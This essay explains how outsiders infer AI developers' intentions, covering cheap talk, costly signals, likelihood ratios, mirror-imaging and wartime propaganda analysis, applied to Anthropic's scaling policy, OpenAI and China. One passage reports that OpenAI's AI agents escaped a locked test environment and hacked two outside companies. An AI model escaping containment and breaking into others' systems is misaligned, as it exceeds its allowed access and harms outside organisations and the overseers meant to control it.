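# Inferring what AI developers intend from public documents and insider testimony

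## What is being inferred, and from which sources

Companies, laboratories and state bodies that train advanced AI models make many of their most important decisions in private. Outsiders have to infer these decisions from what a developer publishes, what it buys and builds, what its employees say, and which of its internal papers become public. Intelligence services have long done the same with foreign governments, and political scientists have studied how they do it. Much of the vocabulary for this kind of inference comes from their work.

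An outsider might ask whether a company would stop training its most capable model yet if its own tests showed that the model was dangerous. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is a useful case because it published an answer and later changed it. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

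Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives the opening question a conditional answer, not a plain yes or no. The conditions concern models able to replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

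### Intention and what people mistake for it

An intention is what an actor has decided to do, or would do if a stated condition arose. It differs from a preference, a forecast and a public position, though one sentence can contain several of these. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). "Infeasible" is a forecast and "undesirable" is a preference. He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That last part states an intention, but the condition is a loss of belief that AI can be built safely at all. One bad test result probably wouldn't cause that, since engineers could treat it as a fault to repair, so the statement, even if sincere, leaves open what Anthropic would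 do in response.

Capability is easier to observe than intention, and it can rule out some actions without showing which of the others a developer intends. A developer without the chips to train a larger model cannot train one this year, whatever its executives announce, but having the chips does not show that it plans to. Likewise, nearly any company can halt a training run, but an outsider cannot infer from this ability whether it would.

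Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how governments read their adversaries, distinguishes a state's plans from its motives for them. Two companies might both intend to stop at a danger sign, one because it fears a catastrophe and the other because it fears lawsuits. They would behave alike until the law changed. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, also describes "opportunistic" states, which want a change in their favour and may have contingent plans for it, but hold back while they expect to lose too much by acting. Outsiders watching such a state in a quiet period would see nothing unusual. Likewise, an AI developer that intended to race if a rival pulled ahead would show no sign of it before then.

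### A company is many people

"Anthropic intends" is shorthand for the intentions of several people. Under the July policy, a designated officer approves the relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. The chief executive and that officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the separate Long Term Benefit Trust. Any of these people may disagree with the others, and the policy they apply today can change before the test result arrives.

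Often a company has not yet made the decision that outsiders are trying to infer. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* cited three unnamed people who said Anthropic was considering a new model launch to counter OpenAI's momentum. Amodei had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. The report doesn't prove hypocrisy, because "considering" describes an internal debate, and a company can want everyone to slow down together while still competing in the meantime. It is some evidence that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but weak evidence about anything else.

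Governments are even harder to credit with a single plan. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes an executive order of 2 June that asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. The period was reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. Three days after the order, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. So within a week, some officials were pushing for more safeguards and others for fewer.

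Observers tend to overlook this untidiness and can mistake it for a plan. Robert Jervis, who founded much of the study of misperception between states, found that people overestimate how much of the harm their opponents do is intentional and underestimate how much those opponents are reacting to events, according to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*.

### Four kinds of source

Public documents are the roadmaps, speeches, blog posts and safety frameworks that a developer publishes. A safety framework is a policy on which dangers the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Executives and communications staff write these documents, usually with lawyers, for customers, regulators, recruits and investors. The documents usually flatter the developer and are worded loosely enough that it can change its mind without contradicting them. Their main strength is that anyone can compare this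 year's text with last year's. Anthropic makes this easy for its safety framework, because the rewritten policy describes the new approach as a change from the old one and the company publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions.

A record of action is a document or trace that someone made to get something else done, such as a building permit, tender, contract or securities filing. Procurement officers, engineers and accountants produce these records for a supplier or an authority that needs the facts to be right, so the records contain less salesmanship. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so it must now file regular reports and faces legal penalties for false ones. Records of action do not show purpose. A permit for a data centre looks the same whether its owner means to train the next model there or to serve customers with the old one. Filings are also slanted,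 because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect the company if things go wrong.

Insider testimony comes from present or former members of the organisation, speaking to journalists, courts, legislators or the public. An engineer may know exactly what a team is building but have heard only rumours about what the board decided. Those who speak out are rarely typical of those who stay. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares were listed, while colleagues content with the company had no similar reason to speak. Unnamed sources may instead be biased in the company's favour, since a company can brief reporters anonymously in its own interest, and a story about a coming launch may help a share sale. Intelligence analysts grade the person and the claim separately, on a scale called the Admiralty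 code.

Internal documents reach outsiders when someone leaks them or when a court or legislature compels their release. Staff wrote them for one another, so they are freer of public relations than anything else on the list, but a memo may still have been written to win a budget or to put an objection on file. A draft that the chief executive rejected looks just like one that became policy. Outsiders also see only selected pages, because a leaker picks the damaging ones and each side's lawyers in a lawsuit pick what helps their client.

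### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

If 40 out of 100 AI companies would stop training when their own tests showed danger, an outsider who knows nothing else about one of the 100 should put the chance that it would stop at 40%. In real cases, this starting figure comes from a base rate, meaning how often comparable actors have done such a thing before.

Now the company declares that safety comes first. Nearly all companies would declare this, say 38 of the 40 that would stop and 54 of the 60 that would not. Of the 92 that make the declaration, 38 would stop, so the declaration raises the estimate by only about one point, from 40% to 41%.

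The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence should change belief. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here that is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, and a ratio of 1 would leave belief unchanged. Silence would be more informative. Only two of the companies that would stop say nothing, compared with six of those that would not, so an outsider should put the probability that a silent company would stop at 25%.

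Suppose instead that a company holds back a finished product for months and loses sales as a result. If 12 of the 40 would do this in a given year but only 6 of the 60 would, the ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.10, or 3, and the estimate rises to 12 in 18, or 67%. The calculation is quicker in odds, where 40 to 60 multiplied by 3 gives 2 to 1. Ratios from several independent pieces of evidence multiply.

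These figures are invented. In practice, the last one is the hardest to estimate, because it is how often a company that does not mean what it says would do the same thing. People who read a sincere-sounding statement tend to ask only whether a sincere company would have made it.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing whether or not it is true. Yarhi-Milo sets out the standard reasoning: actors with good and bad plans could equally well take a costless step, so it gives observers no credible information. Its likelihood ratio is 1. A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies four types of cost to AI:

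- Tying hands: a public commitment, for instance to test models, which embarrasses the speaker who abandons it.
- Sunk costs: money spent at the outset, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs: a price that falls due later and keeps falling due, as when a developer accepts continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: an outlay that the sender can recoup over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

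Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause was an example of tying hands, and a board member described it in similar terms, as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic abandoned the pledge in under three years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded all such promises by AI laboratories as worthless. This loss of trust evidently wasn't enough to deter the company, so the pledge had been weaker evidence of its intentions than it looked. The reversal doesn't show that Anthropic was lying in 2023, because intentions can change, which also makes older evidence about them less reliable.

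Actions can be ambiguous too. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model follows human intentions and values). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that shares rose about 7% when the market opened. If investors reward a delay, a company that cares little for safety might announce one as well, which makes the announcement weaker evidence that a company cares about safety (the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1).

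The share price is a crude measure, though. Rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption had circulated all weekend, and a six-week delay may lose a company ground to rivals in ways that one morning's trading does not reflect. Amodei also described a different delay that is closer to the opening question. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the software that screens out dangerous requests, fell short of the company's own standard. In that case a bad internal finding did cause a delay, but to a release and not to training, which the question was about. Both news reports rely on the same essay by Amodei, so an outsider who reads both still has only one person's account.

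A delay can also have several causes. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Companies also hold back products that are unfinished, and the two kinds of delay look much the same from outside.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) argues that states can convey their intentions through statements alone. A threat risks damaging the whole relationship with the other side, so a state that cares little about the disputed issue has reason not to make one. Making the threat is therefore some evidence that the state cares about the issue. A developer is in a similar position when it tells its largest government customer which uses it will refuse. The statement is easy to make, but a company that planned to give way would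 have little reason to start the dispute.

Jervis had drawn a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are acts meant to convey a message, and a liar can send them as easily as an honest actor. Indices are traits or acts that observers think are hard to fake, because they demand too much of the actor or are too much a part of what it is. Snyder treats the pair as the forerunner of cheap talk and costly signals, but the two pairs match only loosely, since an actor may display an index without meaning to communicate anything. Yarhi-Milo's example is domestic unrest, which some officials read as a sign that a government is about to turn aggressive abroad, although no government stages riots to create that impression. The unrest counts as evidence only for those who believe that troubled governments start wars to distract their citizens.

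The share of an AI developer's best engineers who work on safety would be a fair index, because it is hard to fake for long. Amodei says that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Outsiders know this only because he says so, so his statement is a signal about an index. Independent confirmation would make it stronger evidence, and the evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed, who have access like an employee's, might be able to provide it.

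Real observers do not sort evidence this neatly. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union under Carter and Reagan. Political leaders relied on vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies relied on counts of weapons, which they had been set up to measure. She did not try to establish which group was right. The leaders and agencies resemble, respectively, a journalist who has interviewed the chief executive and an analyst who counts chips.

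### Who acts on these judgements

Legislators act on their reading of what AI developers intend. Company safety frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, and a lawmaker who trusts the promises in them will see less need for penalties. Investors also act on such readings, as the share price showed. Engineers choose employers partly on this basis, and Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. Governments act on their reading of other governments, and Amodei argues against a pause partly because he expects that authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first.

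Rival developers have the most direct use for these inferences. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors have built, what they will soon build, and how careful they are being. If Anthropic mistakes a cautious rival for a reckless one, its commitment to match that rival's precautions, and to delay until it has done so, never takes effect. The rival may see Anthropic carry on and conclude that Anthropic is reckless. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

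## Stating the question so that evidence can answer it

To apply its policy, Anthropic has to judge whether its rivals are careful. Evidence can't settle that until someone specifies which rival, what a careful one would do, and by when. Most questions people ask about AI developers are too vague in the same way, including what a company "really wants". A question can have a true-or-false answer once it specifies which person or body will decide, what they would do, under what condition, and by what date.

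### A question about a company

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An outsider might ask whether OpenAI really wants to slow down, but "slow down" could mean halting a training run, holding back a finished model, or lobbying for a treaty while training at full speed. Altman could also want the whole industry to slow down while planning to speed up OpenAI until that happens.

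This version of the question is testable: if OpenAI learns before 1 January 2028 that one of its models has broken into another organisation's computers, will its chief executive halt training of its most capable model within two weeks and for at least 30 days?

The condition is realistic. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Without the 30-day minimum, a pause of one afternoon would count as a yes.

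Outsiders also need a way to learn the answer. Training happens in private, so they could not tell a halt that OpenAI never mentioned from no halt at all. Release dates are easy to check, but a late release may have nothing to do with safety. It is usually better to ask about the halt itself and name in advance the sources that will settle the question, such as a company statement, a court document or an outside evaluator's report.

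Even a well-written question about an act is an imperfect test of intention. Altman might sincerely intend today to halt training but change his mind by 2028, or someone else might have his job by then. A nearer deadline reduces this problem. Another option is to ask about the decision itself, for instance whether, by 1 March 2027, OpenAI's board has approved a written rule for halting training. That is closer to what "intention" means, but outsiders may have to wait years for a document that settles it, if one ever comes out.

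### A question about a state

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate in 2025 on whether China was racing to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). It concluded that the question was flawed because "China" is not one actor. Startup founders described AGI as their goal, policymakers cared more about practical uses, and investors wavered.

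Translation adds another difficulty. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks without matching people at all of them. If a question asks only whether the phrase appears in an official document, the answer could be yes even if no one in the Chinese leadership was thinking of human-level machines.

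A better question would be whether, if the United States keeps its limits on exports of advanced chips, the Politburo or the State Council (China's cabinet) will approve by 31 December 2027 a programme that pools AI chips from several companies into one project, with the written aim of matching human performance in nearly all mental work. Pooling is sensible to ask about because ChinaTalk named a radical centralising of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, as a sign that its own conclusion might need to change. The aims of a founder such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng need a separate question, and the answers may differ.

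### Listing the explanations before reading

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts, Richards Heuer prefers to compare analysts to doctors, who think of illnesses that could explain the symptoms and then order tests to tell those illnesses apart. He objects to the idea that analysts assemble small facts like a jigsaw until a picture appears, because many pieces fit several pictures, and analysts typically form a picture first and then choose the pieces that suit it. In one study he cites, medical students who said they relied on collecting information thoroughly rather than on forming and testing hypotheses made significantly less accurate diagnoses than average. The students described their own methods, so weaker students may have collected more information because they had no idea what was wrong.

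Writing down rival explanations makes it easier to notice when a favourite piece of evidence fits all of them, but it won't make anyone open-minded. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argues that decision-makers fit new information to the theories they already hold, and that they cannot do without theories. In Jervis's example, Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his own view just as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill's view happened to be right.

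Heuer suggests proposing explanations first and criticising them only afterwards. He also suggests imagining that an unexpected event has already happened and working backwards to how it came about. Suppose a company promises to give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release. An analyst who imagines that the company has broken the promise two years from now will soon think of several ways it could have happened. Five explanations cover most cases:

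- The company means the promise and will keep it. It would hold a model back for the full four weeks even while a rival's new model was taking its customers, which is unlikely under any other explanation.
- The company means the promise but will bend under competition. It would pay for proper testing and allow the full four weeks in quiet months, then cut the tests short soon after rivals launched something. The short tests would cluster around rivals' release dates.
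- The company does not mean the promise. It would make no preparations even when nobody was pressing it: no contract with testers, no gap in the release schedule. Internal messages would discuss the promise as publicity.
- The leadership is divided. Executives would contradict one another, people on both sides would talk to reporters, and the company's practice would change when a particular executive left, even if its rivals had done nothing new.
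- No decision has been made. Engineers on different teams would give different answers in good faith, without any quarrel between them, and the problem would first reach the chief executive days before a launch. A company that never meant the promise would also lack preparations, but its leaders would know privately what they were going to do.

An analyst then gives each explanation a starting probability, based where possible on how often developers have kept earlier promises, and scores the evidence against all five. The explanations must be mutually exclusive, so the analyst has to decide where borderline cases belong. For example, if the chief executive means the promise but the head of product is quietly working to stop it being kept, the case counts as "divided".

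People tend to leave "no decision" off the list, although Jervis points out that intentions are usually not worked-out plans and that an actor may not know what it would do.

Some evidence that looks telling does little to distinguish between explanations. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. An article from the National University of Singapore points out that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. A cynic would see the proposal as publicity. But calling for a pause in the industry that drives its valuation could also have lowered Anthropic's share price, which makes the proposal look sincere. The leadership might also have been divided, with one group preparing the listing while another wrote the proposal. A draft of the proposal from long before Anthropic planned to list would be more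 useful, because it would count against the publicity explanation.

### Assuming that the other side thinks alike

Mirror-imaging is the habit of filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what one would do in its place. According to Heuer, American intelligence had evidence in 1977 of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence on the grounds that South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful.

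India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are the better-documented case. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a report for Congress, recounts that the Bharatiya Janata Party had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". The party took office in late March and tested on 11 May, surprising American intelligence agencies. Heuer writes that most analysts had apparently discounted the promise as campaign rhetoric, believing that economic sanctions and diplomatic pressure would dissuade India. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, called this the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

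The analysts' mistake was understandable. A diplomatic protest had apparently stopped an Indian test in late 1995. In the spring of 1998 Indian leaders told American officials that no hasty action was likely and that a full review of security policy was under way. Meanwhile a small circle of officials and ministers planned the tests and took care to hide the preparations from satellites. But the analysts weighed the drawbacks of a test as Washington saw them, even though India's new government had been elected partly on its promise to build the weapons.

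Heuer also cites Abraham Ben-Zvi, who studied five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever specific reports of preparations conflicted with a broad assumption about what the other side would think sensible, the defenders relied on the assumption. Ben-Zvi chose only failures, so we can't infer from his study how often such assumptions are right. His findings do suggest giving more weight to specific reports that contradict them.

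Mirror-imaging can mislead people on either side of an argument about AI. An American who believes that AGI is a few years away may assume that officials in Beijing believe it too and must therefore be racing to build it. Someone who thinks AGI is hype may assume that executives who talk about its dangers cannot mean it. A safety researcher may expect a chief executive to stop after a frightening test result because the researcher would. Analysts can avoid this mistake by finding out what the decision-maker believes and stands to gain. Where that is impossible, Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only method left, but says analysts should never put much confidence in it.

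### Seeing a plan in improvised conduct

During the Second World War, Londoners developed theories about where German bombs fell, and used them to decide where to live and when to take shelter. After the war, Heuer reports, investigators found that the hits were close to random. The Germans presumably had aims, but the aims changed and the bombers often missed. Londoners noticed the clusters that suited their theories and ignored the rest.

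Governments make the same mistake about one another. From 1965 to 1968 the United States secretly tried several times to open peace talks with North Vietnam, which rebuffed it. Shipler (1997), in *Robert McNamara and the Ghosts of Vietnam*, reported on a meeting in Hanoi where former officials from both sides compared memories. The North Vietnamese had taken the offers for propaganda, meant to make President Johnson look like a peacemaker and Hanoi a warmonger. The Americans described a less organised effort. Nicholas Katzenbach, who had shared responsibility for negotiations at the State Department, said of the offers that "there was always somebody around to sabotage them". McNamara, the former defence secretary, insisted that most of them were not mainly propaganda.

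McNamara had come to Hanoi to prove that both sides had missed chances for peace, so his word alone would be weak evidence. Chester Cooper, who had carried offers around the world, had concluded by the end of 1967 that the diplomatic feelers were "a charade", which was close to Hanoi's view. The accounts fit together best if only some people in Washington meant the offers.

According to Heuer, analysts who assume that actions are centrally directed read too much into remarks by officials who may be speaking for themselves, and mistake inconsistency for deceit. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in July 2026 that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His remark is good evidence of what he thinks but weak evidence of what OpenAI will do. If OpenAI then trains a larger model, that would not by itself show that the company was lying.

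Analysts can also overcorrect by assuming that no decision has been made. In 1998, Indian leaders had already made a decision when they said they were still reviewing their nuclear policy, though it would have seemed reasonable to conclude that they hadn't.

### "We would pause if others did"

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reports that the signatories say no laboratory can slow down alone. Fortune (2026) notes that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly reads Anthropic's June proposal as one for laboratories in several countries to stop together,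 subject to effective verification, because one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

A conditional intention is harder to test than an unconditional one. If a company says it will halt training on 1 March, anyone with access can check on 1 March. If it says it would pause if others did, it can break its word only after the others have paused. Until then, companies that mean it and companies that don't will both keep training, so continued training is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). If the chance that rivals pause is 5% in any year, there is only about a 40% chance that the promise will be tested within ten years.

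A promise to pause training if others do is hard to test, partly because "others" is vague. It might mean two American rivals or every serious laboratory in the world, and a company that regretted its promise could always say that somebody was still training. Two companies that both sincerely intend to pause might also each wait for the other, and so behave just like companies that don't. A testable version for OpenAI would be: if, before 1 January 2028, Anthropic and Google both halt training of their most capable models for 60 days and an outside evaluator confirms it, will OpenAI's chief executive order the same within 30 days?

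Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Such a company would not pause if others did, because it would gain most by racing ahead while they were stopped. Anyone who sincerely says "we would pause if others did" is describing what theorists call a stag hunt or assurance game, where each player prefers to stop as long as the rest do. The two kinds of company differ most sharply when rivals have stopped, so a halt by the others would be the best test of which kind a company is.

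Some lesser events would help in the meantime. A government might propose a draft agreement with inspections, and companies would have to sign it or explain why not. A company that wanted the condition to be met would probably spend money on it, for example by letting inspectors count its chips before any rival agreed to. Anthropic's research institute has announced plans to bring together officials, scientists and competitors to discuss how a pause could work, but such a meeting would cost little.

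When one company halts, its rivals' responses partly test whether they meant their promises to do the same. In November, CyberScoop reported, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which gave any rival that had promised to match others a chance to do so. If none did, that would be only weak evidence of bad faith, because one company is not "others" and six weeks is short. OpenAI's halt in July tests the claim that no company can stop alone. OpenAI did stop, at least briefly, without waiting for anyone, though a pause to deal with a security breach is much easier to justify to investors than an open-ended slowdown.

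## How much analysts have learned from public statements alone

Outsiders who study AI developers often have little evidence except what the developers publish. American analysts twice worked under a similar limit in the 20th century, reading the broadcasts and newspapers of hostile governments. Their work could later be checked against captured German records in one case and secretly obtained letters in the other.

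### Scoring the readers of Nazi propaganda

During the Second World War the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, employed a team to study German radio and press and infer what Nazi leaders expected and intended. After the war Alexander George, one of the team's analysts, checked its inferences against the historical record. George (1956), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, treated the work as a way to learn about an opponent's initiatives from his propaganda, and in 1959 he published a book on the subject.

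The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988) reports that George concluded 81% of the analysts' inferences were correct, counting only those he could check. The memo was written by a methodology specialist at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), which carried on the wartime team's work. A contemporary review of George's book, the CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, adds that he reconstructed 20 cases in detail to illustrate the range of problems the team had tackled. These included whether Germany would attack in Russia in 1943, where it expected the Allies to open a second front in 1942, and what ordinary Germans thought of Nazi information. Because the cases were picked for variety, they are useful for showing how the analysts reasoned but are not a random sample of their work.

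The score has other weaknesses. George was scoring his own former team, and he relied heavily on the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. According to Doob's *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, the manuscript that American authorities salvaged in Berlin covers only January 1942 to December 1943, with many gaps. The score would have left out inferences about matters that German officials never wrote down, and nobody knows whether the analysts did better or worse on those.

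It is also hard to know what to compare the 81% with. Suppose an analyst predicts each month whether the enemy will attack in the next one. Attacks come in one month out of ten, and the analyst is right 81% of the time whether or not an attack is coming. Over 1,000 months, the analyst would predict 81 of the 100 attacks but also raise 171 false alarms, so about two alarms in three would be false. Someone who said "no attack" every month would be right 90% of the time but would never predict an attack. The FCC team answered many kinds of question, most of them less lopsided than this, but an accuracy rate still means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

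### Reading for purpose first

George's analysts asked what the propagandist was trying to achieve, and then what situation would make a propagandist want that. They were less concerned with whether the propaganda was true. In George's model, leaders judge their situation, form expectations and settle on a policy. Their propagandists then choose goals that serve the policy, techniques that serve the goals, and finally words. Analysts see only the words, so they reason backwards from them to the goals, the policy and the leaders' view of their situation.

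Harold Graves, who organised the wartime service, explained this to Congress in 1944 with a story about a boy who has been in a fight. When asked who won, the boy says his opponent didn't fight fair, and his parents know at once that he lost. Graves said German radio stories about enemy atrocities might similarly be a sign that the war was going badly for Germany.

To make that inference, an analyst would:

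- notice that German radio had begun to carry many more atrocity stories;
- infer the purpose, for instance to draw listeners' attention away from the front;
- ask what would give the propagandists that purpose now, such as a defeat they expected listeners to hear about;
- check whether earlier bursts of atrocity stories had coincided with defeats, and whether anything else, such as a real atrocity, could explain this one.

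The conclusion depends mostly on the last step. A parent knows how boys talk about fights, but a congressman in 1944 didn't know German radio that well. The memo's author thinks he would have needed to see the earlier instances before he believed the conclusion. She calls this knowledge "context" and says FBIS had trouble persuading its readers of things its analysts found obvious because the readers lacked it.

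Two of her examples show how a file of old texts helps an analyst judge a new one. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in Chinese airspace. An analyst could safely assume that nothing would follow, because nothing had followed the previous 495. In December 1978 Chinese warnings to Vietnam included threats that, according to the files, China had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Two months later Chinese troops entered Vietnam. She chose the Vietnam example after the event, and one earlier invasion is weak evidence for a rule. Still, the threats were rare and had last appeared before a war, so they deserved far more weight than another "serious warning".

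The analysts tried to make the work more mechanical but mostly gave up. Graves did not know how to begin until someone advised that, to be scientific, analysts should classify and count. They soon found that they could see the patterns without counting. Harold Lasswell, who ran a parallel project at the Library of Congress, had more elaborate quantitative methods, but these simplified too much and took too long for a weekly deadline. One lasting rule was to separate statements by the speaker's authority, so that analysts never gave a leader's speech and a radio commentator's aside equal weight.

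Propaganda can reveal a government's intentions even though its writers know that enemies are reading it. The memo suggests that this is because people tend to keep their words consistent with their actions. A government that has decided on a course of action has to prepare its own people for it, and what it tells them can also limit what it does next.

### Estimating when the V-weapons would come

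In 1943 German leaders promised to use a new weapon to retaliate for the bombing of their cities, but many people in Britain did not believe them. TIME's *The Enemy* reported that some London newspapers dismissed a threat from Goebbels as pure propaganda, and TIME's *One Fell Stroke* described a poll in which 59% of those questioned thought the Nazis were bluffing about their secret weapon.

British propaganda analysts took the promises seriously because Goebbels was making them to the German people, and they assumed he would not deliberately mislead Germans about a gain in German strength. He would have risked little by frightening the British with an imaginary weapon, but if he had promised one to Germans who were being bombed, he would have lost their trust when it failed to arrive. In the theory of costly signalling, this is known as tying one's hands. So a sustained promise to Germans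 was evidence that the leadership believed it had a weapon.

The analysts used the same reasoning to estimate roughly when the attack would come. Breaking a promise was dangerous, and so was making one too early, because the public would tire of waiting. They judged that Goebbels would allow at most three months between promising retaliation and delivering it. If German radio had begun making firm promises on 1 October, for example, the leadership must have expected to attack by about 1 January. CIA's reviewer called the British analysts brilliant and noted that their American colleagues had done less well on the same material.

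Goebbels's diary supports the assumption about his fears. On 18 June 1944, just after V-1 flying bombs began hitting London, he wrote that people were already betting that the war would be over within days. He was afraid they would blame the government when it wasn't, and he ordered press and radio to tone down the revenge propaganda, according to the German Propaganda Archive at Calvin University. Analysts might have mistaken a sudden quiet about the weapons for a sign of technical trouble.

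The three-month rule was a poor forecast of when the bombs would fall. Promises made in 1943 pointed to an attack by the end of March 1944, but the first V-1s reached London in June, a week after the Normandy landings. The rule could only show when Berlin expected to be ready, and new weapons are often late. Anyone who applies it to a company's product announcements will have the same problem.

Britain did not depend on this estimate alone. GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, includes a British air intelligence report on Germany's long-range rocket projects. The propaganda also indicated how soon German leaders thought they could use the weapon, which technical reports seldom do.

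### North Africa, and surprises that nobody announces

The FCC analysts spent 1942 looking for signs of where Germany feared an Allied attack, but they missed any sign that it was worried about French North Africa, where American and British troops landed that November. Unlike the British, they had no briefing to watch for German concern about the region, so they kept searching for German views of a landing across the Channel or in northern Europe.

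This happened because the analysts had put too few places on their list, not because their method was at fault. A German remark about Africa would have seemed irrelevant to the question they were asking. Outsiders who ask only whether a company will pause training could similarly overlook what it publishes about, say, moving the work to a partner. Someone who knew the Allied plan could have told the analysts where to look, but each additional person who knew would have made the secret harder to keep.

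A deeper problem that George discussed is that a government planning a surprise may skip the propaganda that would normally prepare its public, because the propaganda would reveal the plan. When a government always prepares its people for war, its silence is ordinarily some reassurance that it isn't about to attack. But a government that wants surprise will be silent whether or not it is about to attack, so analysts can infer nothing from its silence. Public texts are therefore weakest as evidence of sudden, secret moves, which are often the ones outsiders most want to foresee. George thought analysis could still help policymakers after such a move by showing what the government hoped to gain from it.

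### What the anniversaries gave away

Most American officials in the early 1950s saw the Soviet Union and Communist China as a single bloc. The two had signed a treaty of alliance in 1950 and were on the same side in the Korean War. Yet by the end of the decade they were bitter rivals, and a few CIA analysts had predicted this from reading newspapers.

On 30 April 1952 the CIA's translators and broadcast monitors finished *Propaganda Evidences Concerning Sino-Soviet Relations*. They assumed that neither government would criticise the other openly, so they looked for changes of emphasis. To keep the occasion constant, they counted how often each theme came up in what each side's media published on the anniversary of the Sino-Soviet treaty, and compared the counts for 1951 and 1952.

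The clearest change concerned Soviet aid to China. In 1951 Chinese media gave it somewhat more attention than Soviet media did, as one would expect of a recipient. In 1952 Chinese media mentioned it much less and Soviet media much more. Moscow had also lost interest in the Korean War and in "Western aggression", while China, which was fighting in the war, had not. Both sides wrote less about working together. The analysts thought China might be unhappy with the aid it was getting and Moscow might be trying to make up for it. They also noted that Chinese media were writing more about China alone and less about the two countries together, and that China was giving Japan about four times as much attention as Moscow was.

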